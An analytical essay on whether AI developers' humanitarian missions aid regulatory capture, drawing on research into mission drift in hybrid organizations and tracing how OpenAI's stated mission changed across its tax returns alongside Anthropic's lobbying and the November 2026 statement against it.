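Governments have a legitimate reason to give AI developers access, because the developers know things that officials do not. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve an industry instead of the public. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is especially prone to capture when its technology changes quickly, it knows more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Officials who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) warns that governments treat large technology companies as "impartial experts", which can crowd critics out of consultations. A humanitarian mission could contribute to this by making a company with a stake in the rules look disinterested.

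The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) uses a broader definition, in which capture occurs when a policy both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Weak regulation can therefore be capture, as can a licensing scheme that shuts out startups.

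Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
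| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies press their views on legislators directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies release or withhold information selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people they see as having higher standing | 7 |
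| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Status is the channel closest to the critics' argument about missions, but it came up in fewer than half of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Interviewees more often mentioned knowledge and persistence, which a company can have without a mission. A mission might still help with agenda-setting, since officials may be readier to adopt a list of problems from a company they regard as public-spirited. But the interviews record what experts believed about influence, not measured changes in any law, and the groups interviewed included nobody from the industry. The interviews also predate OpenAI's policy agenda and the election spending of 2026.

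Better evidence for the last step in the critics' argument, that companies can turn a hearing into favorable rules, comes from outside AI. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. It found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and comments from others did not. This supports that step but weakens the critics' case about missions, because ordinary businesses had this influence without claiming to serve humanity. Critics have to show that a mission adds to the influence AI developers would have anyway from their expertise and money.

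Some people doubt that AI developers want the kind of regulation Stigler described. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, and have more often taken advantage of existing rules. An AI regulator would also hear from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies with their own livelihoods to protect, who might capture it instead. This objection does not apply to companies that lobby for weaker rules. For example, *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes an OpenAI white paper as a case of capture. The white paper suggested that European regulators interpret the rules for high-risk general-purpose AI narrowly. By Wei and colleagues' definition, this shows an attempt at influence, and would be capture only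 if the suggestion succeeded and the public was worse off.

### When a moral and a commercial reason support the same rule

The economist Bruce Yandle named a common kind of political alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists wanted laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public, so the bootleggers did not need to persuade anyone or even meet the Baptists. The think tank R Street, which applies Yandle's idea to regulatory capture, adds that such alliances need not be cynical.

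An AI developer can have both moral and commercial reasons to support the same policy. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on advanced chips. Its moral reason is that an authoritarian government could do great harm with the most powerful AI. Its commercial reason is that Chinese developers sell competing models and would build weaker ones with fewer chips. A senator who votes for the controls can cite the moral reason, and Anthropic benefits commercially whether or not that was a motive.

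Choices where commercial and moral reasons would lead to different decisions can help show which drives a company. A company with only commercial reasons would want to keep chips from its Chinese rivals but would still sell its own models to Chinese customers. Anthropic restricted those sales and said this cost it significant revenue. Moral reasons explain the restriction more easily, though it also made Anthropic's position on chips more credible in Washington and its models harder for rivals to study.

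Critics of Anthropic have applied similar reasoning to its warnings about AI's dangers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this theory, frightened officials pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" rather than a predictable machine.

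*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether companies gain from talk of catastrophe among the basic questions on which people concerned with AI's risks disagree. The warnings may make a product seem impressive, but they can also put off customers and invite restrictions. Anthropic's proposal to exempt smaller developers from California's SB 53 counts against the idea that it wanted to burden startups, but is little evidence either way about any advantage over the larger rivals that the law does cover. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had interests too. Wei and colleagues had already observed that companies and investors who accuse others of seeking capture often seem to serve their own interests by doing so.

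### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, but "races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it is not a safe AI company. According to the introduction, they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are in the same race, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

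The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was behind the campaign. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described it as having "joined" the coalition. Six days later, its newsletter said in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center accused Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

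The signatories are unusually varied. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the founders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This variety makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the complaint of one faction, but Eisenberg's point about vague language applies to critics as well as companies. Safety campaigners can read "self-serving regulation" as accusing Anthropic of weakening bills, while people who want faster development can read it as accusing Anthropic of wanting too many rules.

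Yandle's argument also applies to the signatories. Several run or helped found AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. They may sincerely think Anthropic is dangerous and also benefit if customers and officials come to trust it less. Commercial interest does not make the signatories' charges or Anthropic's warnings false.

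Anthropic has defended itself in general terms. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, the company said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Center says it weakened. Ten days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and to show that careful development can succeed commercially.

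This defense answers part of the charge. Anthropic can consistently warn about a technology and build it if it is right that less careful developers would otherwise lead, so the signatories need to show that this belief is wrong or that the company acts recklessly even by its own standards. The charge about lobbying is easier to check, because it concerns what Anthropic asked for on particular bills. The charge about branding has some support, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's founding mission drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community.

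But that support depended on Anthropic's conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". People who follow the company closely were among the first to trust its mission and then to withdraw that trust. Officials, who have less time and technical knowledge, might do so more slowly, which would fit the critics' argument, but Adler's statement is not evidence about officials.

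### How to tell sincere and strategic companies apart

The critics disagree about the companies' motives. Sacks describes a deliberate strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which requires no dishonesty. Barkett thinks the companies' position pushes their leaders toward this language whatever they personally believe. Evidence of sincerity, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, counts against Sacks's account but does little to answer Hendrycks or Barkett, because a sincere company can still be wrong about what benefits humanity and have too much influence over the rules.

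Mission statements cannot show whether a company is sincere or strategic. Even a public stand that requires sacrifice is ambiguous, because a reputation for principle can be worth more than what the company gives up. Better evidence would come from situations in which a sincere company and a strategic one would act differently.

Private lobbying is one test of whether a company's mission is sincere. If the mission is mainly for show, the company would probably ask for weaker rules in private drafts and meetings than in its public letters, whereas a sincere company's requests would probably match. This is hard to check in the United States because federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so the evidence usually comes from leaks or from officials who describe the meetings.

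A change in a company's commercial position, while the facts about risk stay the same, can help show whether its mission or its interests explain its policy. Suppose a developer supports strict testing when it leads the field and testing would mainly slow its rivals. If it falls behind and starts to argue that testing harms innovation, its interests probably explain both positions. If it keeps asking for the tests, the mission is the better explanation. It would help if companies said in advance what evidence would change their minds about a law, because they could not then choose whichever belief was convenient.

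Evidence of this kind could show whether a mission influences what a company requests, but not whether it makes officials more likely to agree. Testing that would require putting the same request to comparable officials with and without the mission language.

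## What research on organizations says: mission drift, and promises that later bind

Researchers who study organizations with a social purpose have mostly set aside whether the stated purpose is sincere. They have seen committed founders end up far from their stated aims, and companies that adopted an ideal for appearances later change their conduct to match it. The first pattern, mission drift, has been studied more, but some communication scholars argue that professing an ideal can itself pull an organization toward it. Most of this research concerns small lenders, job-training businesses and consumer brands, so applying it to AI developers, and especially to their lobbying, takes some inference.

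### Why dependence pulls organizations off course

Battilana and Lee (2014), in *Advancing Research on Hybrid Organizing*, traced the difficulties of hybrid organizations to their combination of forms that society normally keeps apart. Lawyers, banks, donors and job applicants know how to deal with a charity or a company, but a hybrid fits neither pattern, so the people it depends on tend to push it toward becoming one or the other.

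Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, drew on ten years of interviews with people at hundreds of social enterprises, charities and companies. The vast majority said their social and financial goals sometimes conflicted, causing intense tension. Raising money was particularly hard because investors doubted that a business with a social purpose would be profitable, while philanthropists questioned the social purpose of any business that made a profit.

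Charities, unlike most hybrids, cannot legally distribute their surplus to private owners. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), this "non-distribution constraint" helps universities and similar institutions keep to their missions even when money is short. OpenAI loosened the constraint in 2019 by creating a subsidiary whose investors could earn a return.

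A hybrid's board is supposed to keep the organization committed to both its social and its commercial purposes. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identified two problems: the board must answer for both financial and social performance, and it must answer to several groups at once. Social results lack the standard units used to measure financial ones. Investors can withhold money and customers can buy elsewhere, but the people the mission serves often have no way to press their claim.

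Ebrahim and his co-authors also distinguished integrated hybrids from differentiated ones. In an integrated hybrid, the same activity earns revenue and serves the mission, as when a lender earns interest from the poor borrowers it exists to help. Such a lender can drift by charging too much or by choosing richer borrowers. In a differentiated hybrid, a business pays for separate social work. The French recycling network ENVIE, for example, sells goods and also trains and supports the formerly unemployed people who produce them. This kind of hybrid can drift by spending time and money meant for the social work on the business.

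An AI developer's customers are only some of the people it aims to benefit. When a doctor uses ChatGPT or Claude to check a diagnosis, the sale itself provides the benefit. But most of the people who would suffer if an advanced model escaped human control are not customers, and nobody pays separately for their protection. If a developer's policy positions drift, its positions on safety rules are likely to be affected, because most of the people those rules protect bring in no revenue.

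Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), tried to explain why organizations drift in different ways. In their theory, organizations act inconsistently because they face many competing values at once. Leaders may coordinate a change, or it may accumulate from separate decisions by staff. The change may affect the core of the business, such as whom it serves, or only something peripheral.

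In this theory, leaders with little control over their resources accommodate whoever supplies them. Leaders with plenty to spare become undisciplined, as when America Online used its inflated share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Organizations with about as much money as they need are most likely to keep their core unchanged. Grimes and his co-authors proposed this pattern without testing it. If they are right, an AI developer could face both risks. Anthropic's fundraising gives it room to experiment, but its much larger computing commitments keep it dependent on investors and suppliers.

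Grimes and his co-authors define drift as outsiders' perception that an organization's actions no longer fit its image, so a company can reduce drift by explaining itself better, which they call "mission work". It can play a change down, justify it as consistent with the mission, or restate the mission broadly enough to cover the change. OpenAI's 2024 post *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* is a clear case of justification. Coordinated changes also look more like strategy than betrayal. Observers saw Google's move into robotics and health as a natural extension, though both are far from its mission of organizing information. A developer that manages a change in its policy positions well might therefore not be accused of drift, so counting accusations would be a poor way to measure such changes.

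### Evidence from lenders and job-training businesses

In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian microfinance banks, which made small loans to poor entrepreneurs. BancoSol hired experienced social workers and bankers. The social workers cared most about getting loans to the poor and the bankers about repayment and interest, and their disagreements became personal conflicts. Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to care about both aims. Battilana reports that Los Andes managed to keep pursuing both.

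A comparison of two banks cannot establish a general rule, but this one suggests that hiring can matter more than the wording of a mission. AI developers face a similar choice when they build a policy team. A career lobbyist for technology companies and someone from a safety campaign would arrive with firm but different ideas about which laws are burdensome.

Battilana and three colleagues also analyzed data from 2003 to 2007 on French work integration enterprises, which hire long-term unemployed people, sell what they produce and prepare them for other jobs. Time that workers spend with a social worker is time away from the production line, where they earn revenue for the enterprise. Enterprises could do well both socially and financially when they assigned production and social work to separate staff. The successful ones also brought the two groups together to discuss the trade-offs until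 they agreed. The equivalent for lobbying would be a stage at which an AI developer's safety researchers could object to a policy position before the company took it.

Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos studied four such enterprises in *Inside the Hybrid Organization* (2013). The enterprises adopted some practices intact from the charitable world and others intact from business, which Pache and Santos called selective coupling. Earlier theorists had expected organizations under conflicting demands to fake compliance or compromise. Enterprises with commercial origins deliberately adopted charitable practices because they had entered the field with little credibility, a pattern Pache and Santos called a "Trojan horse".

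The charitable practices were real, but an organization's visible social commitments partly reflected how much it needed acceptance. The same could be true of AI developers' policy agendas. A developer might copy a demand for mandatory testing from safety campaigners and a demand for preemption from industry lobbyists, and sincerely support both. Anyone judging that agenda would have to assess each demand separately.

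### What average loan size can measure

Case studies can show how mission drift happens but not how common it is. To learn that, researchers needed a measure they could compare across hundreds of organizations. They found one in microfinance, where many lenders say their mission is to serve the poor. Poorer people usually borrow less, so a lender whose average loan grows faster than local incomes is probably moving toward better-off customers.

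Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, applied this measure to 11 years of data on rated microlenders, covering 379 lenders in 74 countries according to MicroCapital. They also checked whether lenders were moving from group to individual loans, from rural to urban customers, and away from women. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted toward individual loans or urban customers. But when a lender's average profit or average cost rose, its loans tended to get larger. Mersland and Strøm concluded that lenders should focus more on efficiency, since a lender with lower costs has less need of large loans.

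*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), however, found signs of drift among lenders that were commercializing rapidly, whose average loans grew as their mix of clients changed. It used data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, all from 2007. One year of data is weaker evidence of change than 11 years, but the two results are compatible. Earning money does not inevitably cause drift, but drift seems likelier where commercial growth is fast, and few organizations have grown as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic.

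A microfinance lender's average loan can grow without mission drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz, who start from the mission a lender advertises, considered two ways this could happen. Borrowers may take larger loans as their businesses succeed, or a lender may serve some richer customers to pay for its loans to poor ones. AI developers describe something like the second when they say that revenue supports their mission. In microfinance, researchers can check for this by seeing whether the number of poor borrowers grows along with the profitable business. AI developers would need a similar figure for whatever their revenue is supposed to support.

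### A parallel measure for policy positions

Loan size works as a measure because it has several features that a measure of drift in lobbying would also need:

| What the measure needs | In microfinance | In lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| A stated aim | Serving the poor | Making advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone |
| Something to count that follows from the aim | Average loan, relative to local incomes | Requests to strengthen or weaken rules that would bind the company |
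| A starting point | The lender's earlier loans | The company's position on an earlier, similar bill |
| A comparison group | Other lenders in the same country | Rivals that lobbied on the same bill |
| A check for innocent explanations | Whether poor borrowers still get loans | Whether the company proposed an equally protective alternative |

The count could work as follows. Two people who do not know which company wrote a letter would go through the bill and consider only the provisions that would bind that company. For each provision, they would record whether the company asked to strengthen it, keep it or weaken it. The score would be:

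(requests to strengthen − requests to weaken) ÷ number of binding provisions

A company that wanted to weaken everything would score −1, and one that wanted to strengthen everything would score +1. Because bills differ in strictness, the gap between a company's score and its rivals' average on the same bill would be more informative than the score itself. If a developer scored −0.2 on a 2024 bill on which its rivals averaged −0.7, then scored −0.5 on a similar 2026 bill on which they averaged −0.6, its lead would have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. That would suggest drift even if its mission statement had not changed.

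Counting only provisions that bind the company itself would prevent companies from getting credit for burdens on others. It would also leave out Anthropic's proposal to exempt small developers from California's SB 53, since the exemption did not affect Anthropic's own obligations.

The measure would count a reporting deadline the same as a testing requirement unless someone weighted the provisions, perhaps by the cost of complying with them. It would also miss what companies ask for in private. A company may be right to ask for a badly drafted clause to be weakened, so a high score would not prove that its positions benefit humanity. Loan size has the same limitation, since a small loan does not prove that the borrower is better off.

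### When professed ideals pull conduct upward

Research on mission drift studies how organizations move away from their stated missions. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen thought organizations could also grow into them. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility, they objected to the common view that any gap between a company's words and its conduct is hypocrisy. They argued that announcing an ideal is a kind of action, because it raises expectations that employees, managers and critics can use to demand improvement. They also argued that companies would aim lower if they could safely talk only about what they had already achieved.

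This mechanism depends on people taking the words seriously. Matthew Kraatz and Emily Block, whom Grimes and colleagues quote, wrote that an organization's claims about its values become "organization-specific standards" by which others judge it. When activists exposed ethically questionable decisions in Nike's supply chain in the 1990s, the company responded with a code of conduct for its suppliers, and it now publishes information about them. The Port Authority of New York at first treated homelessness as an image problem. When its image kept getting worse, it introduced new policies and partnerships to deal with homelessness itself.

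These examples are weaker evidence than the lending data, because scholars chose them to illustrate a theory. Facebook responded to criticism differently. Its mission had been to make the world more open and connected, but after an outcry over how it handled users' data, its leaders announced a new one, according to Grimes and his co-authors. By changing its mission, an organization can escape pressure to live up to the old one.

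Promises seem to have more effect when someone measures whether the organization keeps them. Battilana describes Digital Data Divide, a Cambodian social enterprise that tracked how many disadvantaged people it hired and promoted. The board once saw from these figures that the enterprise had missed its social goals, and turned its attention back to them.

Outside certification has had mixed results. B Corp certification is a private label for companies that reach a set score for social and environmental impact every two years. In a study of 46 companies that sought the label or seriously considered it, the process led some to invest more in their social goals, mainly when the founders were open to changing how they saw the company.

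A promise to benefit all of humanity is poorly suited to this kind of pressure, because a board cannot measure whether it has been kept. A promise to publish safety tests before releasing a model is better suited. But precision is not enough, since Anthropic dropped its early pledge to pause development even though the pledge was specific.

### When talk takes the place of action

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy and does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but nobody knows whether the policy serves the goal. Bromley and Powell argued that audits, monitoring and demands for transparency have made policy-practice decoupling harder to hide and means-ends decoupling more common.

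A developer has a gap between policy and practice if it publishes a safety policy and ignores it, and a gap between means and ends if it runs every test it promised without knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Both gaps can also occur in lobbying. A company might endorse regulation in public and work against it in private. Or it might sincerely campaign for a law that makes developers publish safety documents, and win, without anyone knowing whether those documents make AI safer.

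This limits how much aspirational talk can help. Critics can quote a company's promises to show that it has broken them, because both the promises and the conduct are open to inspection. It is harder for critics to show that a company is keeping the wrong promise. Their pressure might therefore only get a company to keep promises that have little value.

Talk can also reduce the pressure to act. Grimes and his co-authors point out that large oil and gas companies advertise their investments in alternative energy out of proportion to their small share of the business. People who see the advertisements may conclude that the problem is being handled. Christensen and his co-authors would expect the same advertisements to give critics something to quote. The effect depends largely on whether the audience keeps checking after it hears the promise.

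OpenAI's public language may have lowered expectations in another way. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that, in this language, OpenAI had come to treat ethics as part of safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. This helped win over technical teams, investors and partners, but it pushed questions of social justice aside. An organization that chooses the words for its ideals also has some control over what people can accuse it of neglecting. A study of public language cannot show whether practice inside OpenAI changed in the same way.

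### Drift at OpenAI and Anthropic

Alexandra Andhov of the University of Auckland and Ian Murray of the University of Western Australia traced OpenAI's path from charity to public benefit corporation. According to the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, they found that OpenAI had safeguards for its purpose at each stage, but that these came under pressure from a few major funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital. Their account fits the theory that drift comes from dependence, and it could be true even if everyone at OpenAI was sincere.

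Andhov and Murray distinguish OpenAI's founding legal purpose from its public mission statements, and argue that people who confuse the two underestimate how far the organization has moved. The original certificate of incorporation, for example, said that OpenAI would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Since 2020 the company has sold access to most of its leading models without publishing them. It is hard to call this drift from a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, but easier to call it drift from the certificate, even though "when applicable" is a loose qualifier.

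The OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them, so Andhov goes too far in saying that the mission now rests with "a separate body with no direct control over the commercial operations". Murray and Andhov (2026) were more careful in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, writing that the Foundation formally controls the company but that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

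In Ebrahim's terms, OpenAI has moved from an integrated hybrid toward a differentiated one, in which a company earns the money and a foundation gives it away. Andhov and Murray object that OpenAI's purpose was about how AI is developed and distributed, so grants for curing diseases, however valuable, cannot fulfill it. Grants also cannot make up for the policies the company asks governments to adopt, since one law may affect more people than all the Foundation's spending.

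Ebrahim does not see commercial funding as the problem. He told Tufts Now in *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) that an organization may reasonably conclude that philanthropy cannot pay for its mission, provided it has the guardrails to put purpose ahead of profit.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guardrails may protect against the wrong threat, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. For example, a bidder might offer $110 for shares worth $100 because it plans to save money by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, and so accepts the offer. Directors who foresee this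 will let the company pollute first to keep their jobs.

OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this kind of pressure by limiting their shareholders' power. But they also gave equity to employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want the company's value to rise, as shareholders do, and unlike most shareholders they can cripple the company by leaving.

The main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft promised them all jobs, and Altman was back within days. The employees had a lot at stake. A few months later they could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Some investors had considered writing their investments down to zero during the crisis. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman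 had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed without it.

The chapter's account of the crisis is openly speculative. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because the board had taken them by surprise. Equity also has less predictable effects when staff care about the mission. People who joined Anthropic for the sake of safety could use the same leverage to stop the company from drifting. It is unknown whether they would do so if it cost each of them millions of dollars.

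The chapter considers paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, and raising money through bonds that a company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. But safety is hard to measure, shares that pay out after three years do little to discourage harms that appear much later, and few investors would buy the bonds. The chapter concludes that people who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements. The remaining option is public regulation, which OpenAI and Anthropic are lobbying to shape.

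Battilana, Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay are less pessimistic about hybrids. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they treated OpenAI's crisis as a failure of board management. They argued that hybrid boards work when members have experience of both social and commercial work and a leader keeps them talking. The board chair of IDEES, a French temporary-work business, did this with regular visits between meetings and group dinners afterward. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI's employees had billions of dollars at stake in the board's decisions, and those at IDEES did not.

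Governance Intelligence describes a paper by Fried and Reiter, who think that critics have paid too much attention to commercial drift. They see a potentially unmanageable conflict between investors who want profits and directors charged with protecting humanity, in which the directors might sacrifice too much of the investors' money. If they are right, Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors could endorse laws that hurt the business more than they help the public.

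### What each process would look like in lobbying

If AI developers are drifting from their missions, their requests to governments should change when their dependence on others changes, for example after a large funding round or before a stock market listing. The requests should also move toward the interests of whoever supplies their money, computing power and scarce staff. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic and supplied them with computing power, so one sign of drift would be a developer adopting its suppliers' positions on matters where it used to disagree with them. The mission statement could stay the same throughout, and the company would probably describe each change as a better way to serve the mission.

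The developers' formal safeguards would probably not catch this. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in a paper on OpenAI whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, argues that the company's new structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". A letter to a legislative committee would not trigger a vote by the Foundation or Anthropic's trustees, because it does not change the certificate of incorporation, release a model or replace a director, which are the actions they have the power to block or control.

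If professed ideals are strengthening developers' policy positions, changes should instead come after someone quotes the mission against them. A company might withdraw an objection to a bill after employees or journalists pointed out that it contradicted a published commitment, and the stronger position would then be its starting point on later bills. The effect should be larger for specific commitments than for general ones, and larger on subjects the public follows, such as children's safety, than on obscure ones, such as the wording of a preemption clause. A developer's positions could therefore strengthen on some subjects while weakening on others.

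If a company's talk is replacing action, its public positions would look as good as if its ideals were guiding its actions. The difference would be in where it puts its effort. It might endorse strict testing in an essay while its lobbyists spent their time on electricity supply and preemption. Readers of federal lobbying reports would see little of this.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a rare chance to test for mission drift because it changed the company's obligations on a known date. Researchers can compare the company's positions on state and federal bills before the listing with what it requests in 2027 and 2028, when its staff will be able to sell their shares and it will report results every quarter. OpenAI, which is still preparing its own listing, would be the natural comparison until it goes public.

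## Do the stated missions change when the business changes?

If a mission guides a company's conduct, its wording should stay the same when the company takes new funding, or change first and lead the company to act differently. If a mission mainly helps win acceptance for what the company would do anyway, the rewording should come after the business changes, to match what the company already does.

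OpenAI's yearly tax returns are a good record for testing these predictions. Anthropic has never been a charity, so the test for it relies on its certificate of incorporation and its published safety policy.

### The mission line on OpenAI's tax returns

In its first tax return, for 2016, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", unconstrained by any need to make money. It also said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly as part of a larger community. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared that wording with the wording in each of the next eight returns.

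OpenAI usually signs a return more than ten months after the end of the year it covers, so the text for 2018 shows what the company was willing to sign in November 2019. The table gives signing dates except for 2021, where it uses the submission date on OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule to that return, and 2022, where it uses the extended deadline.

| Tax year | Signed | Change to the mission line | Nearest business event |
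|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | November 15, 2019 | OpenAI cuts the passage about a larger community and openly sharing its plans | It creates its for-profit subsidiary and takes $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 |
| 2020 | November 15, 2021 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | It begins offering GPT-3, a language model, to approved developers in 2020 |
| 2021 | November 15, 2022 (submitted) | "Advance digital intelligence" becomes "build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it | It releases ChatGPT two weeks later |
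| 2022 | November 15, 2023 (deadline) | OpenAI adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | ChatGPT completes its first year, and the board fires Altman two days after the deadline |
| 2023 | November 13, 2024 | None | It has just raised $6.6 billion from investors who want it to restructure |
| 2024 | November 17, 2025 | OpenAI replaces the whole text with one sentence | It completed its restructuring 20 days earlier |

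OpenAI reused the previous year's mission statement for 2017 and 2019. Gioino (2026) counted one change too many in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, since the article prints six versions, which have only five changes between them.

Before making the first cut, OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much research it published. By the time it signed the return, it had also taken on an investor with commercial reasons to prefer secrecy. Either reason could explain the cut.

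The language about money is more revealing, because OpenAI kept it long after the business had changed. Its application for tax-exempt status said that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Donations paid for its work at first, but contributions to the nonprofit fell from $49.9 million in 2018 to $3,066 in 2021, according to filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. By then investors and customers were paying for the research, yet OpenAI still described its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

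Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 in November 2024, with the phrase about not needing to make a profit still in it. Weeks earlier, investors had put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The phrase was defensible if read literally, because the nonprofit itself had two employees and $22.7 million in assets and did not need to make a profit. But the companies it controlled, which did nearly all the work, plainly did need to make one.

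OpenAI also made a less noticeable edit in the same return, to the section on its activities. For 2022, it had written that its related companies were legally bound to pursue the mission, for example by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", and that they would do so "unencumbered by profit incentives". For 2023, it kept only the statement that they were legally bound to pursue the mission. So OpenAI weakened its description of what the mission required a year before it shortened the mission line, and soon after it had accepted the investors' terms.

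### When "safely" came and went

The word "safely" appeared in OpenAI's stated mission in only two of nine returns, beginning with the return for 2022. Gioino reported that OpenAI had removed the word after using it in every earlier filing, but it is missing from the 2018 text in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, the return that OpenAI signed for 2020, and the 2021 text on Intellispect, a website that republishes nonprofit filings.

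In the mission line of all eight of its tax returns for the years before 2024, OpenAI wrote about building "safe AI technology", either by helping the world build it or by building it itself. The return for 2024 was the first whose mission line didn't mention safety.

The correction matters because OpenAI added the word in a return due at the end of ChatGPT's first year, when the company was becoming a large consumer business. If commercial growth simply pushed safety out of the wording, OpenAI should have been cutting safety language then. But critics can reasonably answer that ChatGPT also drew governments' attention to OpenAI, and a company under scrutiny has more reason to talk about safety. Both views can explain the addition, so it does little to decide between them.

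Ebrahim, who noticed the deletion, reads it as an explicit signal that OpenAI puts profits ahead of the safety of its products. He faults OpenAI's board for abandoning its mission of safety and the attorneys general of California and Delaware for letting it, and he thinks both failures of governance harm the public. He acknowledges that OpenAI still discusses safety on its website, but doubts that anyone can hold its boards accountable for safety when its mission does not mention it.

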